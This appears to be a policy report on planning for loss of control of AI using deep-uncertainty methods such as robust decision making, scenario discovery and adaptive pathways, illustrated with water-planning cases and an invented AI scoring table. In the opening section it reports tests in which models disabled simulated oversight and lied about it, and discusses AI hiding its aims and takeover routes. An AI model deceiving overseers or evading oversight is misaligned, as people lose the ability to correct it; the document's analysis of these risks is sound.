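# Planning for AI Loss of Control Under Deep Uncertainty

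## Deep uncertainty and the pace of losing control of AI

Loss of control of AI is a state in which people can no longer correct, constrain or stop AI systems, or can do so only by making extreme sacrifices. It has not happened, and experts disagree about whether it will, by what route, and how quickly. Governments and AI companies still have to decide what to prepare. Planners in defence, water management and climate adaptation have faced similar decisions for decades, and from about 1990 they developed methods for deep uncertainty, their term for situations in which experts cannot agree on a forecast. Whether these methods suit AI depends heavily on pace, meaning how long people would have between the first sign of trouble and the point where they could no longer recover.

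### What counts as loss of control

The definition above is close to the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review for policymakers. That definition covers scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its framework on the distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery. The distinction matters to planners because responders have work to do only if recovery is possible.

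In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared other definitions of loss of control for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and found no consensus. One US Senate bill would count a system that deviates from its operators' rules. The Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 policy document, reserves the term for a system so capable that it escapes every human effort to contain it. Stix and colleagues then plotted twelve published scenarios by severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm) and distinguished three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" does some harm, but operators contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be. The definition in the *International AI Safety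 Report 2026* excludes ordinary deviation.

When loss of control begins, and how quickly it appears to unfold, depends on how it is defined. Early AI safety writing treated it as a threshold, where a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or does not. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats it as a matter of degree, in timing as well as severity, and notes that a chatbot that gets round one guardrail is technically a case. If such cases count, loss of control is a slow process that began years ago, but it has not started if the term is reserved for a system that its operators cannot switch off.

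Loss of control could also happen in different ways. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a common distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or because competitors are doing the same. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control even if no AI gains it, if AI disrupts their affairs badly enough.

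### Abrupt, fast or slow

The pace of loss of control is the time from the first detectable weakening of human control to the point where people can no longer restore it. Estimates range from weeks to decades.

On the abrupt view, loss of control takes weeks. An AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, the improved version does the same work better, and the system soon becomes too capable for its supervisors to control. The British mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith among the writers who describe AI systems seizing control rapidly. A system that hid its aims and then acted would also leave people very little time, because they could not respond until the problem was detectable. The evidence on concealment is mixed. According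 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in laboratory tests and then made false statements about it, and leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. However, researchers did catch the behaviour, and the models in such experiments typically failed in basic ways.

On the fast view, losing control of AI takes a year or two. AI systems speed up AI research by doing more and more of it, but experiments still need chips and time, and a system still needs access to money, networks and machines before it can do much harm. Supporters can point out that the length of task AI agents can manage unaided has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grows nearly elevenfold in two years, even without acceleration. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report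 2026* reported that agents still lost track of longer tasks; by the end of the year, they often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But loss of control would also require a system to be inclined to undermine its operators and in a position to do so.

On the slow view, people could lose control without any AI system going rogue. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also cannot run without human labour and thought, so they must keep people reasonably well off. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI becomes cheaper and better than people at almost every job, that dependence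 ends. Firms that insist on close human oversight would then lose to competitors that don't, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to heed its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not notice and stop a gradual loss of control because the pressures spill over from one part of society to the next. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on shaping policy and opinion. Asking the state to redistribute the gains makes citizens dependent on the state just as their leverage over it weakens. Meanwhile, growth may be excellent, so the usual statistics would look healthy. The argument is causal and does not include a measurement of how fast this would happen. It also assumes that AI replaces human cognition in all domains, whereas earlier machines replaced particular tasks. *Why do we need social singularity?* critiques the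 mechanisms in this argument and in a related account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress.

A slow loss of control can still be quick by the standards of government. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. Critch placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

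The three views are also compatible. Kasirzadeh describes damage that accumulates until a single event triggers irreversible collapse. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, thinks sudden disempowerment is unlikely but expects a slow-rolling catastrophe that could end in sudden breakdowns. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US policy institute, assumes something similar in its framework of warning levels, and its *Q&A* (2026) borrows Ernest Hemingway's line about going bankrupt: "Gradually, and then suddenly." On such accounts, the whole process may last years, while the final stage, the only one everybody recognises, may last days.

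### What the pace decides

A planner who responds to a warning needs time twice over: time to recognise the sign, and then lead time, which is the time it takes to decide on a measure and put it into effect. If recognition takes *D*, the measure has lead time *L*, and the pace of loss of control is *T*, then a measure that waits for the warning helps only if

*D* + *L* < *T*.

Suppose, for illustration, that officials need three months to agree that a warning sign is real and eighteen months to pass and enforce a law. If control is lost in six weeks, the law comes too late, and only measures already in place can help. If losing control takes two years, the law takes effect with three months to spare. If it takes fifteen years, there seems to be time for several attempts at legislation.

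The slow case is only partly reassuring. Drift produces no single alarming event, so *D* may run to years, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right about lobbying and dependence, *L* grows as the drift continues. Similarly, in IST's warning levels, people can still intervene and correct course at level 3 but may start to lose that ability at level 4, where a system may be actively concealing what it does.

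Waiting for better evidence is risky, and the size of the risk depends on how quickly control could be lost, which nobody knows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma", because early action may be ineffective or even harmful, while late action may leave society exposed. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, go further and argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken as knowledge improves. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing a border does the most good while little is known about the disease, and much less once the disease has spread.

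### From risk to deep uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can calculate, as an insurer does with house fires, from uncertainty, which they cannot. John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line in 1937. He considered the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead uncertain, and wrote of such matters, "We simply do not know." He did not consider roulette uncertain, because its odds are known.

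Later writers replaced the single line with a scale. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019), the field's standard handbook, uses four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance, and splits the fourth in two.

| Level | What the planner can say about the future | Example | Usual approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One future is clear enough | Mail delivery | Vary a model's inputs slightly and check the results |
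| 2 | Several futures, each with a probability | Which supermarket queue to join | Statistics; choose the best expected outcome |
| 3 | A few plausible futures, without probabilities | Whether to keep an umbrella in the car | Find a fixed plan that does acceptably in most of them |
| 4a | Many plausible futures, and no settled model of how they arise | Which profession to enter | Prepare, monitor and adapt |
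| 4b | Only that the future is unknown | An event to which nothing in the past pointed | Prepare, monitor and adapt |

Level 4 is deep uncertainty. The usual definition comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND Corporation study (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003). Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable its outcomes are, or how to value them. Because disagreement is enough, a decision-maker can face deep uncertainty even when each expert is confident in their own forecast.

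The pace of losing control of AI meets all three conditions for deep uncertainty, though not equally. People disagree about how the system works, since control could be lost through self-improvement, concealment or economic drift, which are different mechanisms with different early signs. They also disagree about probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some experts find loss of control implausible while others find it likely enough to deserve attention, and it attributes the split to disagreements about future capabilities, how the systems will behave, and how people will deploy them. People disagree less about values in the extreme case, since hardly anyone welcomes extinction, but they disagree a good deal about relative disempowerment, in which humans grow richer while their say in the economy shrinks.

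Past forecasts of AI progress give some reason to be modest about predicting it. Kolt and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematical problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to "resist AIs for several years at least". Earlier models had solved 2% of the problems, but OpenAI's o3, a model of the same period, solved over 25%. One missed forecast does not prove that prediction is hopeless, and people who prefer to use probabilities would answer that good forecasters expect to miss sometimes.

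### Predict-then-act, or monitor and adapt

In most formal planning, planners settle on a forecast and then pick the best plan for it, an approach its critics call predict-then-act. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, grant that this works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. When they are not, it tends to fail in one of two ways. Either the parties argue about the forecast and never decide what to do, or they agree on a forecast, act on it with confidence, and the future turns out differently. The Channel Tunnel is a clear example of the second failure. Most of the passenger forecasts left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferries, and passenger numbers were still below the forecasts twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994.

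The alternative is to monitor and adapt. Planners choose first steps that hold up reasonably well across many futures, then decide in advance what to watch and what to do if it changes. The indicators they watch are called signposts, and the value at which an agreed change of plan begins is called a trigger. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, stresses "in advance". Competent officials always have some notion of a plan B, but they usually improvise it once things go wrong. An adaptive plan writes it down beforehand as if-then statements.

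All this takes effort, and it is not always worth it. Marchau and colleagues give three conditions under which it probably is: the uncertainty is deep, the system is too complex for expert intuition, and decision-makers have many options. Loss of control of AI easily meets the first two. The third again depends on pace. If control could be lost within weeks, few options would remain after the first sign, and most of an adaptive plan's value would come from what it put in place beforehand.

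### Where the methods come from

The methods grew out of an argument about computer models. In the early 1980s RAND was investing heavily in combat simulations, and some of its staff doubted them. Then Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and a British task force set out on a two-month voyage to retake them. The doubters thought it would be fair to ask the modellers to predict the result, since everyone knew which forces would meet. The modellers declined, saying that their models existed to provide "insight". Robert Lempert, who tells the story in the handbook by Marchau and colleagues, thinks the doubters should instead have asked whether the models could help Britain decide which forces to send and how to use them.

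Steven Bankes, also at RAND, turned that idea into a method in 1993. Some models combine the known facts and, once validated, can be used as substitutes for the real world. Others, which Bankes called exploratory, show what follows from a given set of assumptions. No single run of an exploratory model should be trusted, but thousands of runs can show which assumptions make a plan fail.

The US Army's Army 21 exercise, meant to plan doctrine thirty years ahead, began by extrapolating trends. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed starting from the existing plan instead. Planners list the assumptions the plan depends on, work out which could fail within the planning period, and set signposts to show when one is weakening. They then take shaping actions to try to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail where that would be welcome, and hedging actions to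 prepare the organisation in case it fails. The method gained a wider audience when the collapse of the Soviet Union upset many assumptions at once. Dewar and colleagues acknowledged that nothing done in the short term could prove that it worked. They tested whether planners found it useful, which is much weaker evidence than showing that plans turned out better.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes joined these strands in 2003. They used computers to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios and looked for strategies that performed reasonably well across them, trying the approach first on global sustainable development. Their method became robust decision making, which tests candidate plans against many computed futures, finds where they fail and revises them. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published adaptive pathways, a method from Dutch water management that lays out a plan as a map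 of alternative routes with the conditions for moving from one to another. The Delta Programme, the Dutch government's long-term effort on flood protection and fresh water, built the approach into its planning, with a review of its main decisions every six years.

Applied to AI, this tradition supports planning for many futures and adapting as signs appear. Two competing approaches also start from not knowing the pace at which control might be lost. One is to plan from a single detailed scenario. Its supporters reason that people prepare better for a concrete sequence of events than for a thousand abstract ones, but Lempert and colleagues object that any one story about the long-term future is bound to be wrong. The other approach is to weight futures by probability, so that planners can spend more on the likelier ones. Climate researchers have disagreed about this for years. Some hold that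 the science does not support reliable probabilities, and others reply that if experts refuse to supply numbers, people who know less will supply their own.

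## Robust decision making: testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making (RDM) lets planners test a plan even when they cannot agree on a forecast. A plan is robust if it performs well compared with the alternatives in many plausible futures, even if it is not the best plan in any of them.

### Why start from the plan

Lempert and colleagues describe robust decision making (RDM) as running the usual analysis backward. In the usual approach, predict-then-act, people must agree on assumptions before they can agree on a decision. RDM's developers think the assumptions are harder to agree on. A farmer who doubts climate change and a climate scientist may never agree on how much rain will fall in 2050, but both might accept a water plan that would work under either forecast.

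When a policy rests on a forecast, its opponents can also easily attack the forecast and ignore the policy, which may be sounder. And analysts who need predictions tend to study what they can predict, which may not be what the decision depends on.

A dispute over American terrorism insurance shows the problem with testing a plan against a single future. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. In 2002 Congress guaranteed to cover losses from very large attacks, on condition that insurers offered cover again. By 2007 it had to decide whether to renew the guarantee, and members wanted to know whether it cost taxpayers money or saved it. That depended partly on how much a future Congress would pay to owners who had no insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had no way to represent this uncertainty, so they assumed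 Congress would pay nothing and concluded the guarantee was costly.

RAND's analysts varied the payment from 0 to 100% of uninsured losses and ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most were the size of the payment and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses, about twice those of 2001. The guarantee saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of both. The two agencies would have reached the same conclusion if they had assumed almost any payment other than zero. Congress renewed the guarantee.

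Lempert and colleagues say the analysis played a significant part in the debate, though Congress may well have had other reasons. A forecaster who put probabilities on the size of the payment would have caught the same mistake. The example is therefore better evidence against hiding uncertainty in a single number than against using probabilities.

### Framing the problem

An RDM study begins with a discussion. Officials, experts and the people affected draw up four lists, which practitioners abbreviate as XLRM:

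- X, the exogenous uncertainties: things that matter to the result and that the planners do not control.
- L, the levers: the actions open to them.
- R, the relationships: how actions and uncertainties together produce results, usually in the form of a simulation model.
- M, the measures: how the participants will judge the results.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, provides a small, clear example. Its 2005 plan aimed to supply a fast-growing region by raising groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, but did not account for climate change. RAND helped the agency re-examine the plan in 2007. The uncertainties included the future climate, the price of imported water and the agency's ability to meet its own recycling targets. The levers were investments in recycling, storage and efficiency. A water-planning model supplied the relationships.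 The measure was cost, including the cost of shortages, and the agency defined failure as a total at least 20% above the original best estimate.

Any factor left out of X keeps the same value in every run, so the analysis cannot show that the plan depends on it. The M list requires less agreement in advance, because participants who value different things can each add their own measure and debate the trade-offs after seeing the results.

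### Running the model many times

The model in an RDM study is exploratory in Steven Bankes's sense, so analysts learn by comparing runs. They have to choose those runs carefully because they cannot try every combination of values. Six uncertainties with ten possible values each already make a million combinations, and a realistic model may take minutes or hours per run.

The usual solution is Latin hypercube sampling, which Torres Lahoz, Lima Azevedo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*. For 200 runs, analysts divide the range of each uncertainty into 200 equal slices and draw one value from each slice, so that the runs cover the whole range. They then combine the values for different uncertainties at random. RAND used a sample of 200 cases for the Inland Empire plan. When reading the results, it is easy to forget that an even spread does not mean the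 analysts think all the futures are equally likely.

Analysts also have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. In an early climate study, Robert Lempert and David Robalino compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology, using a model with thirty uncertain inputs. They accepted only futures in which the model reproduced economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, then searched for the most varied set they could find. The resulting 1,611 futures still differed by up to a factor of ten in their emissions for the middle of this century.

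Lempert and Robalino also required that new technology spread no faster than the fastest rate on record. That limit seems reasonable for energy, but in a study of how quickly people might lose control of AI, it would exclude the abrupt cases before the analysis began, and experts disagree most about those cases.

Each run produces one score for one plan in one future. The scores form a large table with plans down the side and futures across the top.

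### Scoring the plans

*S*(*p*, *f*) is the score of plan *p* in future *f*, where higher scores are better. There are two common ways to judge a plan from its scores across futures.

Satisficing means choosing a plan that is good enough in as many futures as possible. The participants set a pass mark *c* and count the futures in which each plan reaches it:

*N*(*p*) = number of futures *f* in which *S*(*p*, *f*) ≥ *c*

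The most robust plan is the one with the largest *N*(*p*). The Inland Empire agency used a rule of this kind, but with an upper limit on cost instead of a pass mark. Its 2005 plan exceeded that limit in about 120 of the 200 cases.

A fixed pass mark works well when there is an obvious standard, such as a legal limit on pollution. It is less useful when some futures are so bad that every plan fails in them and others so easy that every plan passes. Regret corrects for this by comparing each plan with the best that anyone could have done in the same future. If *B*(*f*) is the highest score that any of the plans achieves in future *f*, then

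*R*(*p*, *f*) = *B*(*f*) − *S*(*p*, *f*)

A regret of zero means that the plan was the best available choice for that future. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, finds each plan's largest regret and picks the plan for which it is smallest:

choose the *p* that minimises max over *f* of *R*(*p*, *f*)

The rule needs no probabilities, but a single future can determine which plan it selects. Many RDM analysts therefore count the futures in which a plan's regret stays below some limit. This still compares each plan with the best available one but gives less weight to the worst case.

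Decision theorists have proposed other rules. Abraham Wald's rule picks the plan with the best worst-case score, while Laplace's treats all futures as equally likely and picks the plan with the best average score. No rule is best in every situation, and different rules can rank the same plans differently, so RDM practitioners often discuss which rule to use at the start. This makes the choice transparent, but two competent teams could still recommend different plans to the same client based on the same table.

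### Finding where a plan fails

A manager who knows that a plan fails in 120 of 200 runs still needs to know what to worry about. Scenario discovery is a search through the runs for the few conditions that best describe the failures. The most common tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

PRIM starts by labelling every run 1 if the plan failed and 0 if it did not. It then draws a box around all the runs, with one dimension for each uncertainty. At each step, it tests removing a thin slice from either end of each dimension, typically a slice holding 5% of the runs in the box. With six uncertainties, there are twelve possible slices. The algorithm removes the one that leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box, and repeats this until few runs remain. The method is called "patient" because each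 slice is thin, so one bad cut removes few runs.

The output is a series of boxes, each inside the last, and the analyst chooses among them. Two numbers guide the choice:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

Suppose a plan fails in 120 of 200 runs and a box holds 80 runs, 72 of them failures. The box's coverage is 72/120, or 60%, and its density is 72/80, or 90%. A larger box with 150 runs and 108 failures would raise coverage to 90% but lower density to 72%, because it would include more futures in which the plan works. Analysts also want a box that restricts only a few uncertainties, because a scenario with many conditions is hard to remember. Decision trees, the main alternative, often score better on coverage and density, but Torres Lahoz and colleagues note that the trees tend to need too many separate regions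 for people to understand.

For the Inland Empire plan, the search picked out three of the six uncertainties. Costs ran high only when rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain soaking into the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change cut imports more than expected, all together. Otherwise the plan did reasonably well. Knowing these conditions is much more useful to a water manager than knowing that the plan has a failure rate of 60%.

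Scenario discovery can mislead when runs are scarce. Arzamasov and Böhm (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, built a test problem with five inputs, only two of which affected the outcome. With 100 runs, PRIM restricted the irrelevant inputs too, because the sample contained only nine real failures and these happened to leave gaps in the ranges of those inputs. They then tried 33 test problems with 400 runs each. When they repeated the search on fresh samples of the same problem, the final boxes shared on average only about 43% of their combined volume. Quadrupling the runs raised this to 47%.

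Arzamasov and Böhm found a partial remedy by training a machine-learning model on the existing runs and using it to label 100,000 new points for PRIM to search. This gave boxes of similar quality with about a quarter of the simulations. But the machine-learning model can only generalise from the original simulations, so the method saves computing time without adding knowledge of the world. Before planners start monitoring the conditions that scenario discovery identifies, they should check that the same conditions appear in a second sample.

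### Revising the plan

Once the participants know where a plan fails, they look for ways to fix it and run the revised plan through the same futures. RAND first added a rule to the Inland Empire plan that every five years the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and invest more if the gap had grown too large. This kept the original plan's first steps and cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. Adopting every proposed improvement at once would have removed nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out. The agency chose the five-yearly check with some extra recycling and storage, which left 25 failures.

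Those figures assume that the agency always acts when the rule requires it. The simulated managers never miss a review or lose a dispute over water rates, so 25 is closer to a best case than to a realistic estimate.

The participants may also compare the revised plans by asking how likely a dry future would have to be for the more expensive plan to be the better choice. Someone who thinks the real chance is well above or below that level can then decide without settling on an exact figure.

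A careful team also tries to disprove its own conclusion. Lempert and Robalino found that a carbon tax combined with subsidies was more robust than a tax alone, but they had closely examined only six of the thirty uncertainties. They used an algorithm to search the rest for futures that would overturn this result. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

RDM has no formal stopping rule, so the process ends when the participants are satisfied. Researchers have not established when teams that start from different framings will arrive at the same plan. Building a suitable model also often costs more than the decision-maker can afford, which is one reason so many of the examples come from water agencies, whose engineers already had models of their reservoirs.

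### The Colorado River Basin Study

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012) is one of the largest uses of RDM in official planning. The Colorado and its tributaries supply nearly 40 million people and irrigate nearly 5.5 million acres, and the users hold rights to slightly more water than the river has carried in an average year. In 2010 the bureau, the federal agency that runs the river's main dams, and the seven states that share the river began studying how the river system would perform through 2060. RAND first tested RDM on the problem, and the bureau then adopted it for the study.

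The bureau had previously planned around a single projection of demand. This time it used six, with yearly demand in 2060 ranging from 18.1 to 20.4 million acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). It combined these with four supply scenarios. One assumed that the river would behave as it had over the past century, two drew on reconstructions of its flow over nearly 1,250 years, and one used 112 projections from climate models. The analysts also tried two assumptions about how the bureau would operate the largest reservoirs after 2026. These combinations produced 23,508 futures, and the bureau's existing model was used to simulate the river month by month in each.

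The middle of the supply range fell short of the middle of the demand range by 3.2 million acre-feet a year by 2060. The RDM analysts then looked for conditions that would make the system fail, whereas predict-then-act planners might only have looked for that much water. One of the main tests was whether Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, would drop below 1,000 feet above sea level.

Scenario discovery showed that Lake Mead was in danger if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. The long-term average on record was about 15 million, and similar conditions had already occurred on the river. The existing system could therefore fail without climate change, so even a sceptic about climate models would have to take the risk seriously.

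The bureau then asked the public for proposals and received more than 150, including one to tow icebergs to California. It reduced them to about thirty types of measure and grouped them into four portfolios. Portfolio B favoured proven technology with a reliable yield, such as desalination, while Portfolio C favoured measures that used little energy and did less environmental harm. Portfolio A contained every measure in B or C, and Portfolio D contained only the measures in both. In the model, a simulated manager checked the reservoirs and recent flows each year and, when they were too low, started the next measure on the portfolio's list.

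Carrying out everything in Portfolio A as soon as it became available cut the failure rate at Lake Mead between 2041 and 2060 from about 19% to 3%. But by 2060 the portfolios would cost $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year if flows resembled those of the past century, and $3.6 billion to $5.8 billion under the climate projections.

The 19% is the average of four very different rates: 7% if the river behaves as it did in the past century, 9% and 16% with the older flow records, and 44% with the climate models. Averaging them gives each view of supply the same weight. Somebody who trusted only the climate models would start from 44% and still face about 11% with Portfolio A in place. RDM's developers prefer to avoid probabilities, but any count of successes and failures across futures depends on how many futures of each kind the analysts include.

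Evan Bloom of RAND extended the work in 2015 by comparing fixed plans with adaptive ones. Keeping the current arrangements led to high regret in dry futures, and building everything at once led to high regret in wet ones. Plans that added measures as conditions worsened did fairly well in both. But Bloom found that if a severe decline in the river's flow was about 30% likely, the options in the study would probably not be enough, and the region would need more drastic measures, such as water markets or new forms of pricing.

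The bureau did not choose a portfolio, because the study was meant to give the states a shared technical basis for negotiation. The states have gone ahead with some of the low-regret measures. But in July 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation reported, in *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), that four years of talks had not produced consensus on long-term rules for the reservoirs. It proposed a ten-year framework for setting the rules as conditions change, and described the existing rules as "not robust enough". Those rules date from 2007, before the study, so their failure is not evidence against RDM. The states' failure to agree does suggest that people who share an analysis may still not reach a shared decision. The bureau has kept the method, and in the draft it issued in January 2026 it measured robustness by the share of futures in which Lake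 Powell, the other large reservoir, stays above a given level.

### An invented example: three plans for AI

Suppose a government is comparing three plans for dealing with the loss of control of AI. "Light measures" means voluntary reporting and some funding for safety research. "Strict limits now" means binding restrictions on powerful systems from the start. The "adaptive plan" starts with moderate rules and tightens them if human control appears to be weakening. The table below scores each plan out of 100 in four futures, in which control does not erode, erodes slowly, erodes fast or erodes abruptly. Each score combines safety with the benefits people get from AI. All the numbers are invented, and the regret is in brackets.

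| Plan | No erosion | Slow | Fast | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light measures | 95 (0) | 85 (0) | 30 (40) | 5 (55) |
| Strict limits now | 54 (41) | 65 (20) | 70 (0) | 60 (0) |
| Adaptive plan | 85 (10) | 80 (5) | 60 (10) | 15 (45) |

If the planners forecast the slow future and choose the best plan for it, they pick light measures, which score 85 compared with 80 for the adaptive plan. That five-point gain exposes them to a thirty-point loss if control erodes fast, because light measures then score 30 and the adaptive plan scores 60.

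Now suppose they consider only three futures, leaving out the abrupt one because they find it far-fetched. Light measures have a largest regret of 40, in the fast future. Strict limits have a largest regret of 41, in the future where control never erodes, because they give up many of AI's benefits unnecessarily. The adaptive plan's largest regret is only 10, so minimax regret clearly favours it. RDM's supporters hope for this kind of result, in which a plan is the best choice in none of the three futures but close to the best in all of them.

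Adding the abrupt future changes which plan wins, even though the plans and their scores in the other futures stay the same. The adaptive plan scores just 15 in the abrupt future, because control is lost before the tighter rules take effect. Its largest regret rises to 45 and that of light measures to 55. Strict limits win because their largest regret stays at 41, which is now the lowest.

With a pass mark of 50, light measures pass in two of the four futures, strict limits in all four and the adaptive plan in three. Satisficing therefore favours strict limits too, but only narrowly. They score 54 if control never erodes, so a pass mark of 55 would tie them with the adaptive plan at three passes each.

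The choice of futures can thus decide the result, and planners cannot calculate from the table whether the abrupt future belongs in it. They will leave it out if they consider only what has happened before. If they include every disaster anyone can describe, the most extreme one will determine the answer under minimax regret. Some critics would weight the futures by probability instead, and some reject regret as a guide altogether.

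Supporters of RDM can fairly reply that the table narrows the disagreement. Under minimax regret, people who favour the adaptive plan and people who favour strict limits disagree about whether to prepare for an abrupt loss of control, though they may have thought they disagreed about AI in general. Whether to prepare is still a hard question, but it suggests where to improve the plan.

Suppose the planners add an emergency measure to the adaptive plan, such as a tested way to shut down large data centres within hours. This lowers the plan's score by two points in each of the three milder futures and raises it by ten in the abrupt one, giving scores of 83, 78, 58 and 25. The plan's largest regret falls from 45 to 35, and it now beats strict limits under minimax regret even with the abrupt future included. But it still falls short of the pass mark of 50 in that future, so strict limits remain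 the choice under satisficing. Many people would choose the improved adaptive plan if a score of 25 means a costly recovery, but they would have good reason to insist on the pass mark if it means that nobody regains control.

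## Adaptive pathways: plans that change at agreed signs

The adaptive plan in the invented example tightens its rules if human control appears to be weakening. A government that adopted it would still have to decide which measurements indicate weakening and what reading triggers the change, and estimate how long the tighter rules would take to work. Three closely related methods help with this: assumption-based planning, dynamic adaptive planning, and dynamic adaptive policy pathways (adaptive pathways for short).

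### Load-bearing assumptions

Assumption-based planning focuses on a plan's load-bearing assumptions, the ones its success most depends on. The most likely to cause nasty surprises are those that are also vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them false within the planning period.

In a 2002 book on the method, Dewar uses the example of a first date at a restaurant. The plan obviously depends on the other person saying yes. It may also depend on that person liking seafood, an assumption the planner may never notice. The weather forecast is a signpost for dinner on the patio. Taking an unreliable car to a garage is a shaping action, because it makes a breakdown less likely. Asking a neighbour in advance to lend a car is a hedging action, because it prepares for a breakdown that happens anyway.

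Unstated assumptions are hard to find because everyone in the organisation shares them. For the Army 21 exercise, Dewar and colleagues asked sixteen people at RAND, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine waking up after thirty years asleep and to guess the Army's new role. They could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, such as whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman. Their questions showed which changes they thought plausible and important. The researchers matched these questions to assumptions in the Army's plans, and a workshop then worked out what the Army should do if four of those assumptions failed.

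Workshop participants found it much easier to define signposts for technology than for politics. A rival that wanted to defeat American long-range weapons would have to demonstrate its countermeasures before fielding them, and the usual interval between those steps gave a rough timetable. But no single event would show that the United Nations had taken over America's role as peacekeeper. Even if it intervened in three of the next four conflicts, people could dispute what that meant. Dewar and colleagues also wanted signposts that were hard to fake, since an opponent may send false signals. An AI system that hid its aims would create the same problem.

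The method is weak when several assumptions fail together. Ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations. Dewar and colleagues recommend studying the ten failures one at a time, with rare exceptions, because planners could not work through all the combinations. That is sensible for a workshop, but planners using this approach would probably have missed the problem with the Inland Empire water plan, which became too expensive only when three conditions occurred together. RDM examines such combinations by computer, so the two methods complement each other.

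### Act now or wait for a sign

An organisation can rarely take every shaping and hedging action at once. Dewar and colleagues decide which ones can wait by first asking whether there will be any warning that the assumption is failing. If there will be, an action can wait as long as the warning will come early enough to carry it out. If there won't be, the action can wait only if planners could still complete it soon enough after the failure for it to help. Otherwise, they should consider acting in the near term.

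The US Army's budget was already fixed for the next two years, so the soonest its planners could redirect money was after that.

Dewar and colleagues take their best success story from Peter Schwartz's account of planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field, off Norway. The project assumed that gas prices would stay high, which depended partly on an informal agreement among European countries to limit Soviet gas and oil to 35% of their markets. Shell's planners imagined that the Soviet Union might open up to the West, which would end the limit and push prices down. They identified politicians who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev. As hedges, Shell worked to cut the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When the oil price fell, Shell could buy reserves for half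 what they had cost six months earlier.

This is encouraging, but it is one company's success, described in hindsight. Judging the method would also require knowing how many companies paid for hedges against price falls that never came.

### A runway on paper

Dynamic adaptive planning applies the same ideas to making a new plan. Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel describe its five steps in the handbook by Marchau and colleagues. Planners define success, assemble an initial plan, protect it against foreseeable problems, choose signposts and triggers, and prepare the responses.

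Their example is a simplified version of the choices facing Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport. Schiphol wants to keep its market share while limiting noise. Its main airline, KLM, accounts for more than half of its scheduled flights and might move many of them to Paris. Southwesterly winds almost halve the number of flights the airport can handle in an hour, and climate change could make such winds more common. Building a sixth runway immediately would be expensive and perhaps unnecessary. The initial plan therefore uses the existing runways more efficiently, pays for noise insulation, and designs a sixth runway without building it. If the winds get worse, construction can start sooner because the designs are ready. Economists call this a real option because the airport pays for the ability to build later without being obliged to build.

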